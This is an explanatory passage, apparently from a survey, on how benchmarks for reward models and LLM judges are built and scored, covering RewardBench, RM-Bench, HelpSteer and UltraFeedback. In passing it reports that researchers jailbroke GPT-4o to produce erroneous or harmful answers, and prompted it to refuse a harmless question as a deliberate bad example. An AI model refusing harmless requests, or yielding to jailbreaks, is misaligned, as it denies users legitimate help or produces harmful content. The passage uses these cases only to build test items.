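Convincing errors are harder to insert into ordinary prose. For RM-Bench's chat items, Liu and colleagues started with 519 prompts about factual matters. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each. They then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training, to make GPT-4o produce a second version with factual errors. Human annotators checked that the first answer was correct and that the second contained an error, which left fewer than 200 prompts.

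Liu and colleagues used similar methods for safety. To get a bad answer to a harmless question, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, they instructed GPT-4o to be overcautious, which made it refuse. For the 284 harmful requests, the refusal came from GPT-4o and the harmful answer from a version of Llama without safety training. Unlike the other pairs, these have answers from two different models, and differences in style may make them easier to judge.

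For the Focus items in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite each user's question, then used answers to the rewritten versions as wrong answers to the original. One user had asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The model changed this to questions about the bombings' effect on international relations, their environmental impact, or changes in American public opinion. Answers to these questions may be well written and accurate, so a reward model has to detect that they do not address what the user asked.

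The idea comes from LLMBar, a collection of trick questions for LLM judges. LLMBar also supplied most of RewardBench's hard chat items. Malik and colleagues checked that the method worked but did not check each of the 495 items. If a rewritten question stays very close to the original, its answer may also be acceptable for the original, and the procedure would not catch this.

Frick and colleagues object to inserted errors because these may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. In the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2, some wrong answers come from models told to make subtle mistakes, and others from models that got the facts wrong unprompted. Malik and colleagues found that items were hardest when all the wrong answers were natural mistakes, which suggests that reward models can partly detect inserted ones. But natural mistakes alone yielded too few items, so somewhat more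 than half of the domain uses inserted errors. Reward models' scores on the different versions of the domain correlated above 0.85, so inserted errors seem to raise scores without greatly changing which reward models do well.

### Labels from human votes

The other half of Preference Proxy Evaluations is the largest set of human labels among these benchmarks, with 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues first drew 50,000 votes on answers from 20 popular models, weighted so that each model appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates and conversations with personal information, used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove harmful ones, and took a random sample of the rest.

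Each label is the choice of the person who asked the question. Nobody checked whether that person chose well, and Frick and colleagues rely on the number of votes to average out individual mistakes and tastes. They avoided both LLM judges and expert annotators, whose preferences could bias the labels. The builders can easily collect new votes from the same website when new models appear, which also helps if developers have trained on the old set.

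*JudgeBench* argues against relying on votes, because people without the relevant knowledge may choose the longer or more plausible-sounding answer to a difficult question. It says answers should be judged first on whether they follow the instructions, then on whether they are correct, and on style only when both answers meet those two conditions. Malik and colleagues also avoided votes, because they thought a benchmark should not turn some people's tastes into a target for everyone.

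These objections are strongest for mathematics and coding, where Frick and colleagues also have checkable answers. They are weaker for a request such as a birthday poem, which has no correct answer. The preference of the person who asked for the poem is about the best evidence available of which of two versions is better.

### Labels from LLM judges

Zhou and colleagues built RMB almost entirely from GPT-4's ratings. Fourteen models, from weak to strong, answered the prompts. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was given a general description of helpfulness or harmlessness and listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have. It then rated each answer on a five-point scale for how well it showed those features.

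Zhou and colleagues paired answers with different ratings, but only if the gap was below 2.5 points, so that the pairs would not be too easy. For example, an answer rated 4 could be paired with one rated 5 or 2, but the answers rated 5 and 2 could not be paired with each other. This produced more than 18,000 pairs. They also used the ratings to build lists with one winner and at least two losers, to test Best-of-N.

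To check GPT-4's labels, three annotators compared the answers in a sample of 200 pairs, with no tie option. They agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. On RewardBench's pairs, agreement was similar for helpfulness (74.8%) but higher for harmlessness (89.1%). Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference in harmlessness to RewardBench's simpler safety items, which pair a refusal with a harmful answer, whereas RMB also compares two harmless answers. The check estimates how reliable the labels are but does not correct them, so the pairs that the annotators never saw keep GPT-4's labels.

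RewardBench contains a few GPT-4 labels too. Lambert and colleagues made 105 pairs from GPT-4's ratings of MT-Bench answers. The easiest pairs match an answer rated 10 with one rated 1, and the hardest match a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. The researchers read every pair and threw out about 10%, often because of factual errors. In the hardest group the two answers mostly differed in style, and the researchers kept GPT-4's preference if they could see some reason for it.

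Reading the pairs did not catch every problem. The prompt in one of the remaining pairs asks how often certain words appear in a paragraph about the Amazon. The chosen answer gives 2 for "Amazon" and the rejected one gives 1, but the word appears 7 times. GPT-4 had rated one of these answers 9 out of 10.

RewardBench 2 kept a Factuality item only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the correct answer. Claude's choice confirms only that the chosen answer is the best of its set, not that it is free of errors or that each of the other three contains one. The rule also cannot remove mistakes that both models share. Malik and colleagues checked only some of the items by hand.

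GPT-4o has a smaller role in the Safety domain. Each category of request has a rubric that describes an appropriate response, which may be a partial refusal. GPT-4o judged the answers against this rubric, and Malik and colleagues then verified every item themselves. In one item, a user asks for detailed instructions for building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct answer declines and explains the risk of infection, while the three wrong answers give instructions.

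Malik and colleagues left out several of CoCoNot's categories, including questions on subjective matters and requests that treat the model as a person, because people disagree about how a model should behave in those cases. Most recent models handle the remaining requests as the rubrics recommend, so wrong answers were hard to find, and the team had to add older or less cautious models and use simple jailbreaks.

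### What filtering removes

Every filter changes the difficulty of a benchmark as well as the quality of its labels. The rule that two models must agree removed about 30% of the Factuality items. Some of these were probably mislabelled, but others may have been correctly labelled but hard to judge. If so, the remaining items are easier than the original set, especially for reward models that make the same kinds of judgement as GPT-4o and Claude. Lambert and colleagues saw a similar danger in human filtering. They told their checkers to remove pairs in which both answers were wrong, but not to skip pairs because the choice was hard, since this would make the benchmark artificially easy.

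The amount of human checking varies widely, even within a benchmark. In RewardBench 2, people verified 895 of the 1,865 items, covering all of Precise Instruction Following, Math, Safety and Ties. The other 970, slightly more than half, rely on agreement between two models or on the method that produced the wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Size | Format | Source of prompts | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
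| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts | One chosen and one rejected answer | Mostly existing tests | Inserted bugs, reference solutions, stronger and weaker models, GPT-4 ratings; checks by hand |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | One correct and three wrong answers; several correct ones in Ties | About 70% unpublished user messages | Programs, majority answers, rewritten questions, LLM judges; checks by hand on about half |
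| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | Three correct and three wrong versions, nine comparisons | Existing tests | Inserted errors, known solutions, code tests, prompted refusals; human checks |
| *JudgeBench* | 350 pairs | One correct and one wrong answer, both by GPT-4o | Existing exams, puzzles and contests | Known solutions and code tests |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, votes | 16,038 pairs | Two answers by different models | Chatbot Arena users | One user's vote |
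| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 2,555 prompts | 32 answers by one model | Five existing tests | Known solutions and checking programs |
| RMB | About 3,200 prompts, over 18,000 pairs | Pairs, and lists with one winner | Mainly WildChat users | GPT-4 Turbo ratings |

RMB has more pairs than Preference Proxy Evaluations has votes, but the two sizes are not directly comparable because RMB draws several pairs from each prompt. If GPT-4 misjudges one answer, the mistake can affect every pair that includes that answer.

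### When the right answer depends on a profession

The benchmarks in the table mostly use questions that a careful general reader, a program or a strong model can judge. A general reader may not know what a sound legal answer contains. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *LegalRewardBench*, a set of 1,331 pairs on Chinese law, with tasks that range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. They chose questions that already had a reference answer and collected responses to them from about 30 models. Except in the drafting tasks, they asked the models for an analysis followed by a conclusion, because a correct conclusion can hide faulty legal reasoning.

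Before any scoring, annotators with legal training used the reference answer and their own knowledge to write rubrics listing what a sound response must contain. Fixed rules then scored answers to tasks with a definite result, such as predicting a prison sentence, and a commercial language model scored answers to the other tasks against the rubrics. In each pair, the better answer had to score at least 10% higher than the worse one and rank in the top half. An annotator checked each pair against the rubric, and Huang and colleagues kept only the pairs where the annotator agreed with the automatic score.

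Specialist rubrics did not remove disagreement. In a separate double-blind check of about 67 pairs (5% of the total), annotators agreed with each other about 79% of the time when they could declare a tie, and with the automatic labels about 80% of the time. The sample was too small to say much about each type of task.

The chosen answers are also a third longer than the rejected ones on average, and almost twice as long in tasks that involve predicting or planning a decision. Part of this difference is natural, since a complete legal analysis takes more space. But it would also raise the score of a reward model that simply favours long answers. Writing both the chosen and the rejected answers in short and long versions, as in RM-Bench, would show how large this effect is.

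### When the right answer depends on a person

The best answer to a question about what to read or how to spend a free weekend depends on who is asking, whereas a legal question usually has a standard answer that specialists can recognise. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from an existing dataset, LaMP-QA. Each question comes from a different user, and the dataset also includes that user's earlier questions and a list of points the user would want an answer to address.

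Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote both answers in each pair. Its instructions were to cover the user's points in the chosen answer and avoid them in the rejected one. Ma and colleagues wanted the two answers to be equally good in general and to differ only in how well they suited the user. Five annotators rated all 5,660 answers from 1 to 5, and a final checker sent unsatisfactory ones back for rewriting. On the personal points, the chosen answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 across the three subject areas, and the rejected ones averaged about 1.5.

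The chosen answers were also more helpful on average, scoring between 4.9 and 5.0 compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones, and they were slightly more accurate and relevant. These differences matter because the main test gives the reward model no information about the user, so the model has no direct evidence of what that user wants. Ma and colleagues left out the user's history because ordinary reward models have not learned to use it, and adding it lowered their accuracy.

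The best model nonetheless reached about 76% in one subject area. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to overlap between the personal points and general ideas of what makes an answer good. The main test therefore seems to measure general quality to a considerable extent. A test of personalisation has to supply some information about the person. Ma and colleagues try this in further experiments, where a separate model lists the user's likely wishes based on their history.

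In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) put the preference into the prompt instead, and reversed the usual order of construction by producing the answers before the final prompts. They started with 3,371 candidate prompts from existing tests and ended with 1,097 finished items. For each item, language models first wrote four answers to the original prompt in different styles. Zhou and Li defined a style by five features, such as formality, technicality and conciseness, each with five levels, and required any two styles for the same prompt to differ by at least eight levels in total. A model then wrote a new prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best of the four.

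One original prompt asks about the meaning of "armed robbery". The new prompt written for a short, highly formal answer asks for a precise legal definition, and the one for a long, casual answer is about explaining the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, which show whether a reward model changes its ranking when only the wording of the request changes. Every item therefore has four answers and twelve prompts.

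This design controls for style more completely than separate pairs can. Each answer is correct for one request and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that always prefers the same style does no better than guessing. It gets exactly 50% of the pairs right and picks the best of four answers 25% of the time.

The labels are valid only if each new prompt singles out one answer. Two language models reviewed the items, GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements, and Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% by hand. They also checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness, so that those answers too would differ mainly in style. Because each prompt describes the kind of answer it calls for, RMGAP tests whether a reward model follows a preference the user has stated, not whether it can infer an unstated one from information about the user.

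## Building and scoring a benchmark of absolute ratings

In a benchmark of absolute ratings, each item has a prompt, one rated answer and usually a rubric that describes what each point on the scale means. Many items also include a reference answer, an example that deserves the top rating. A reward model or LLM judge scores the answer, and the benchmark measures how closely its scores follow the ratings.

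### Test sets with both human and GPT-4 ratings

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) divides the quality of an answer into 12 skills, such as logical correctness, factuality and readability, with a five-point rubric for each. It uses 1,740 prompts from 122 existing datasets. GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most for each prompt, then rated the answers. For a random 200 prompts, ten people who had studied subjects such as mathematics, economics and chemistry also rated the answers of four chat models, with three people assigned to each prompt. Later work reuses this subset as about 2,000 items with both human and GPT-4 ratings. Four models and 200 prompts give only 800 answers, so an item is presumably one answer rated for one skill.

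*The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) has 765 prompts covering nine capabilities, including reasoning, safety and tool use. Each prompt has its own rubric. For example, when a user who normally wears size 230 in sneakers asks whether the same size will do for dress shoes, the rubric is whether the answer explains that sizes differ between brands and styles. People wrote about half of the prompts, GPT-4 drafted the rest from those examples, and the researchers revised or removed poor ones. GPT-4 and four other judges rated answers from 103 language models on a scale of 1 to 5. Fewer than 30 crowdworkers rated 2,780 of the answers, all from four of the models, and native speakers of ten languages rated 420 more on the multilingual prompts.

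### Test sets rated only by GPT-4

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained open models to work as judges and needed rated answers to test them on. They took 80 prompts each from MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, an older set of chat questions, wrote a rubric for each prompt by hand, and had GPT-4 write the reference answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 then rated the answers of four chat models from 1 to 5, which gave 320 rated answers per set.

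They built a third set, Feedback Bench, by choosing each rating first and then instructing GPT-4 to write an answer that deserved it. The label is this requested rating, not one GPT-4 gave after reading the answer. This method produces equal numbers of answers at every point of the scale, but an answer written to deserve a 2 may actually deserve a 3. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with 1,000 answers to 200 prompts.

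### The human-rated HelpSteer datasets

Nvidia made the HelpSteer datasets mainly to train reward models, and human annotators supplied all the ratings. For the first dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), Nvidia hired about 200 annotators in the United States through a contractor. They rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each answer got ratings from only one annotator.

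One rating per answer proved too noisy, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators, from a pool of about 1,000, rate each of the 21,362 answers in the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*. If the three ratings for helpfulness differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which helped keep their ratings consistent. The team left out prompts containing code because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge it, and held back 5% of the data, roughly 1,070 answers, for validation.

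Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings of each answer. It reached 0.79 after they dropped the samples whose ratings were still more than two points apart, about 10% of the total. Part of this improvement is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree raises the agreement among the rest even if the discarded ratings were reasonable. In all, the team and its contractor excluded about half of the annotations.

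Training on HelpSteer2 produced much better reward models than training on HelpSteer, even though HelpSteer2 is smaller. With the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a base, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 66.1% to 88.8%. The datasets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their rating procedure, so the extra annotators may account for only some of the gain.

| Test set | Rated items | Raters | Scale |
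|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK | 2,001 | Ten people; GPT-4 | 1–5, one rubric per skill |
| BiGGen Bench | 3,200 by people, 68,805 or more by GPT-4 | Crowdworkers and native speakers; GPT-4 and other models | 1–5, one rubric per prompt |
| Vicuna Bench | 320 | GPT-4 | 1–5, one rubric per prompt |
| MT-Bench with Prometheus rubrics | 320 | GPT-4 | 1–5, one rubric per prompt |
| Feedback Bench | 1,000 | GPT-4, as the target when writing | 1–5, custom rubrics |
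| HelpSteer | 37,120 | About 200 people, one per answer | 0–4 on five attributes |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 | About 1,000 people, at least three per answer | 0–4 on five attributes |

### Pearson and rank correlation

Most rated benchmarks report a correlation between the model's scores and the reference ratings. Pearson correlation measures how close the two come to a straight-line relationship. For scores $x_i$ and ratings $y_i$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

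$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Rank correlation uses only the order of the items. Spearman's version replaces each number with its rank and applies the same formula. Kendall's version is the share of item pairs that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, usually with an adjustment for ties.

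Suppose that five answers have reference ratings of 1 to 5, and two invented models score them:

| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Answer 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Answer 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10, 6 tied |
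| Average error in points | | 1.48 | 1.20 |

Model A ranks the answers perfectly and both its correlations are perfect, but it is badly miscalibrated, giving the worst answer a 4. The miscalibration doesn't matter for Best-of-N, where only the order counts. But a developer who showed users every answer scored 4 or higher would show them all five. Someone with a few reference ratings could easily correct this, since multiplying Model A's scores by 5 and subtracting 19 gives exactly the right numbers.

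Model B has the smaller average error, but no rescaling can separate the four answers it scored the same. Its correlation of 0.71 looks respectable because the model singled out the best answer. If it had given all five answers a 4, the correlation would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

Pearson and Spearman correlations differ when scores are in the right order but unevenly spaced. Compared with evenly spaced ratings, scores of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0 would have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 but a Pearson correlation of 0.88.

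Rated benchmarks normally calculate one correlation across answers to many prompts. This puts scalar reward models trained on pairs at a disadvantage, since their scores have no common scale from one prompt to the next. Such a model could order the answers to every prompt correctly and still have a low overall correlation. LLM judges and models trained directly on ratings, such as Nvidia's, are better suited to this format.

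### How closely GPT-4's ratings follow human ones

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that human ratings of FLASK's 2,001 items average 3.81, with a standard deviation of 1.10, while GPT-4's average 3.62, with a standard deviation of 1.32. GPT-4 was thus slightly stricter and spread its ratings more widely. Ye and colleagues also noticed that people tended towards middle ratings.

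Similar averages are weak evidence of agreement on individual items. Ye and colleagues report correlations between GPT-4's ratings and the human raters' of 0.73 (Pearson), 0.68 (Spearman) and 0.54 (Kendall). Given the spreads above, the Pearson correlation means that the two ratings of an item typically differ by about 0.9 points, several times the gap between the averages.

How closely GPT-4's ratings match human ratings depends heavily on the skill. The correlation was 0.90 for logical correctness and 0.22 for readability. People agreed with one another least about readability. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for logical correctness and 0.09 for readability. GPT-4 could hardly have matched human ratings of readability when people agreed so little with one another.

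Without the reference answer, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.73 to 0.57. It fell less without the rubric (to 0.70) or without the written explanation before the rating (to 0.68). A reward model in ordinary use has no reference answer, so 0.73 describes GPT-4 under favourable conditions.

The evidence on detailed rubrics is mixed. In FLASK, Ye and colleagues found that rating each skill separately agreed with human ratings better than giving one overall rating, which had a correlation of 0.67 with them. On BiGGen Bench, rubrics written for each prompt worked best, but FLASK's skill rubrics did worse than general criteria. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because FLASK chose its skills first and then matched them to suitable prompts, whereas BiGGen Bench's prompts came before its rubrics.

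Language models may also agree with each other for reasons that people do not share. In the FLASK results of *Prometheus 2*, ratings from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, and those from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a correlation of 0.57. The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with each other. Kim and colleagues present this as a sign that strong evaluators agree, but it also means Claude looks considerably better when GPT-4 supplies the labels than when people do.

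On BiGGen Bench, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had an average correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.48 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or feel) to 0.72 for grounding (keeping to the given instructions and context). These figures probably overstate its agreement with people in general, because Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to select the crowdworkers. Candidates rated trial items and had to reach a correlation of at least 0.6 with an earlier version of GPT-4, and 27 of the 102 went on to the main task. None of 1,000 simulated raters who chose middle ratings passed. The rule was meant to exclude such raters, but it would also exclude careful people who disagreed with GPT-4.

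A different problem with Feedback Bench is that its labels are the ratings GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answers, not ratings of the finished answers. When the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rated the finished answers, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.74 with those labels. On Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, where the labels came from reading the answers, repeated ratings by the same version had correlations of 0.93 and 0.95. The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus model, trained on data made in the same way as Feedback Bench, predicted the Feedback Bench labels better than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.86, but reached only 0.47 on Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench. It had apparently learned what GPT-4 writes when asked for an answer worth a particular rating, which is of limited use for judging other answers.

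Kim and colleagues checked these three sets against human ratings of 45 answers. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for Prometheus. These correlations are encouraging, but the sample is too small to show which model agrees more closely with people, and it left out mathematics and coding.

### Unstable and tied ratings

The test sets above treat a judge's rating as fixed. Girrbach and colleagues measured how much it changes when the judge repeats the task. They took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and had 12 open-weight judges rate every answer ten times. Three of the models were trained specifically as judges. The judges had a rubric but no reference answer, and the sampling settings allowed some randomness, as is common in practice.

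For each answer, Girrbach and colleagues found the judge's most common rating and counted how many of its ten ratings matched. The share was 70 to 80% for the most consistent judges and 40 to 50% for the weakest, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2. A developer who asks for one rating may therefore get something other than the judge's usual rating at least a fifth of the time. Always taking the most probable output would remove this variation but would not reduce the judge's uncertainty.

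The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, as usual, with many ties. On a scale of 1 to 10, strong judges gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8, and the chosen answers only slightly more. Girrbach and colleagues compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences in two ways. Strict agreement requires the chosen answer to have the higher rating, while lenient agreement also accepts a tie. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on the five-point scale, strict agreement was 50.1% and lenient agreement was 92.6%.

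Subtracting one from the other gives the share of ties:

| Judge and scale | Agrees with GPT-4 | Tie | Opposes GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Llama's ratings seldom conflicted with GPT-4's, and most of its shortfall in agreement came from ties. The longer scale helped Llama, raising strict agreement by 11 points and opposition by only 4. For InternLM the two rose by almost the same amount, so its extra distinctions were no better than guesses. A longer scale can reduce ties usefully only if the model can already distinguish the responses.

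The comparison of scales is less certain because the published prompt for the ten-point scale describes ten levels but tells the judge to give a whole number between 1 and 5. The averages above 7 show that the stronger judges generally followed the ten levels, but the contradiction may have confused weaker ones.

### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

Like Tripathi and colleagues, Girrbach and colleagues get finer ratings by averaging the points on the scale, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each. They tell the judge to reply with nothing but a number, read off the probability $p(i)$ of each point $i$ on the scale, and calculate the weighted average:

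$$\text{score} = \sum_i i \times p(i)$$

Suppose the judge gives one answer a 20% chance of a 7, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9, for an average score of 8.0. Another answer, with chances of 10%, 60% and 30%, scores 8.2. The most likely rating for both is 8, so written ratings would usually tie, but the averages put the second answer ahead. The method involves no random sampling, so the same input always gets the same score.

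Girrbach and colleagues tested seven judges on ten pairwise benchmarks and seven sets of rated answers, including FLASK and BiGGen Bench. They broke ties between written ratings at random, which gives half credit for each tie on average. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for written ratings from 1 to 10 and the second is for weighted averages:

| Judge | Average pairwise accuracy | Average Pearson correlation |
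|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% → 80% | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 74% → 80% | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% → 71% | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% → 57% | 0.55 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 64% | 0.53 → 0.29 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% → 0% | 0.36 → none |

Weighted averages matched or beat written ratings on pairs for only three of the seven judges, although the paper describes them as doing so consistently. All three Qwen models got worse with weighted averages, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to badly calibrated probabilities. Prometheus failed completely because it did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number. The prompts also differed, with a paragraph of feedback coming before the written ratings but not before the weighted ones. Skipping the feedback may explain some of the losses, as it had also lowered GPT-4's correlation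 with human ratings on FLASK.

Even the three judges that improved on pairs gained almost nothing on the rated sets. The reference ratings in those sets are mostly whole numbers, or averages of them, so a judge loses little by giving whole numbers too. On pairs, a judge loses half a point on average for every tie, so breaking ties well directly raises accuracy.

Girrbach and colleagues tried two other ways of reading a judge's internal signals. One method asks the judge whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. This worked well on pairs for the Qwen models, with 80% accuracy for Qwen3 32B. But most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and for every judge they correlated less with the reference ratings than written ratings did. The other method trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's internal activations for good and bad answers. Probes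 raised Prometheus's accuracy on pairs from 66% to 73%, so its activations contained usable information about quality that its output probabilities did not reflect. However, probes need labelled training data, and for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B they also correlated less with the reference ratings than written ratings did.

In a further test, closer to Best-of-N, 22 language models each answered 1,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini ranked the answers to each prompt. With weighted averages, the Spearman correlation with this ranking rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene, but fell from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3 14B. The gains show closer agreement with GPT-5 mini, but people might have ranked the answers differently.

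## Labelling preference data with GPT-4

Anyone using GPT-4 to label preference data has to decide what criteria to give it, how many answers to show at once and in what order, whether to ask for reasons, and how to turn its output into a chosen and a rejected answer. These decisions are the same for training data and benchmarks. UltraFeedback, the dataset that Cui and colleagues released in 2023, is a useful example because many later projects copied its design or reused its data.

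### Collecting answers to compare

Cui and colleagues started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The answers came from a pool of 17 models, of which three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard) and the rest were open, such as Llama 2 and Alpaca 7B. Four models, drawn at random, answered each prompt, for a total of 255,864 answers. Each model also received a randomly drawn principle, such as admitting uncertainty, which made the answers more varied.

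The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that a strong model's style would not reveal which answer was better. With Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, similar styles appear in both better and worse answers.

GPT-4 was one of the 17 models in the pool, so it rated some of its own answers. With four models drawn for each prompt, this should have happened on about 24% of prompts, or roughly 15,000. OpenAI's models received the highest average ratings on every aspect. They were probably the strongest models in the pool, but judges can also favour their own answers, and the averages are consistent with both explanations.

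### Writing the rating prompt

Cui and colleagues took four measures to reduce noise in GPT-4's ratings. The first was to have it rate instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness in separate requests. When a judge rates only overall quality, the weight it gives to a factual error relative to clear writing may vary from one rating to the next.

They also described each score from 1 to 5. For instruction-following, a 1 means the answer is irrelevant, a 3 can mean it achieves the task's goal but ignores restrictions such as a required format, and a 5 means it meets every requirement.

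The third measure was to put all four answers in the same request. A judge that scores answers separately may be stricter with some than with others. The dataset is meant to show which of the four answers is best, so a small shift in strictness can reverse a preference. Rating the answers together also takes four requests per prompt instead of sixteen.

The evidence that this worked better is weak. GPT-4 had also critiqued each answer separately, in the role of a teacher, and given it an overall score from 1 to 10. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model with the average of the four aspect ratings and another with these overall scores, adding the same human-labelled data to both. On WebGPT, a set of human preferences that neither model had trained on, the first reached 65.2% accuracy and the second 62.0%. On three other human-labelled sets, the difference was one point or less. The two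 kinds of score differed both in the number of aspects and in whether GPT-4 saw the answers together, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Some of the overall scores also turned out to be wrong.

The last measure was to ask GPT-4 for a written reason with every rating. Cui and colleagues say the reasons came before the scores, so that GPT-4 could reason through each answer before rating it. In their printed example, however, most ratings appear above the reasons. If GPT-4 wrote them in that order, those reasons could not have influenced the ratings, because a language model writes from beginning to end.

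Some prompts ask for a verdict without reasons. The prompt in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) forbids any explanation and asks only for "a", "b" or "c" (a tie), with a confidence between 0 and 1. These short answers are cheaper to generate and easier for a program to read, but a human checker has no reasons to compare with the verdict.

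### Shuffling and swapping the answers

A model that reads several answers at once may favour one because of its position. Cui and colleagues found an extreme case in SteamSHP, an older reward model that reads both answers together. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, SteamSHP picked the correct answer 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and 38.8% when it came second.

The simplest remedy for the position effect is to put the answers in random order. This doesn't correct any single label, but it stops the effect from consistently favouring the same model. A more thorough remedy is to ask for each judgement twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had judges score two answers side by side on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then score them again in the other order, and averaged the scores from both rounds.

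Averaging a judge's scores over both answer orders cancels a constant position bias, because each answer benefits from it once. Suppose the judge adds a point to whichever answer comes first, and that answer A deserves a 7 and answer B a 7.5. With A first, the scores are 8 and 7.5, and A wins by mistake. With B first, they are 7 and 8.5. The averages are 7.5 for A and 8 for B, so B correctly wins. Real position effects are less regular, and some labellers instead record a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order, as Bansal and colleagues did. Both methods double the number of requests.

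Four answers can appear in 24 orders, so shuffling them is the only practical option for a design like UltraFeedback's. Cui and colleagues don't mention shuffling the answers for rating, but they did randomise the order when GPT-4 compared their finished chat models.

### From sixteen scores to one pair

A program then has to extract the ratings from GPT-4's text, and some replies will not follow the requested format. Argilla's example code for cleaning a preference dataset marks a pair as a tie if the ratings are equal or missing, and swaps the chosen and rejected labels if the rejected answer has the higher rating. Treating missing ratings as ties prevents false preferences but mixes failed extractions with real ties, so it helps to count the failures separately.

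In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is a detailed guide that confidently recommends hot water, which shrinks wool. Answer B is brief but correct, and admits that an old stain may not come out. Answer C is vague, and answer D is mostly about cotton.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
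| Honesty | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain average | 4.00 | 4.25 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| Average with helpfulness counted twice | 4.20 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 2.20 |

B wins under the plain average, which Cui and colleagues used. If helpfulness counts twice, A wins on the same sixteen GPT-4 ratings. The plain average is also a choice of weights. It gives truthfulness and honesty half of the total weight between them, and a developer of a medical chatbot might want to give them more.

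Four answers form six pairs, and Cui and colleagues used as many of these as they could. They trained on 340,025 pairs from UltraFeedback, about 11% fewer than six per prompt would give, presumably because of ties. They also kept some of the information about distance by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

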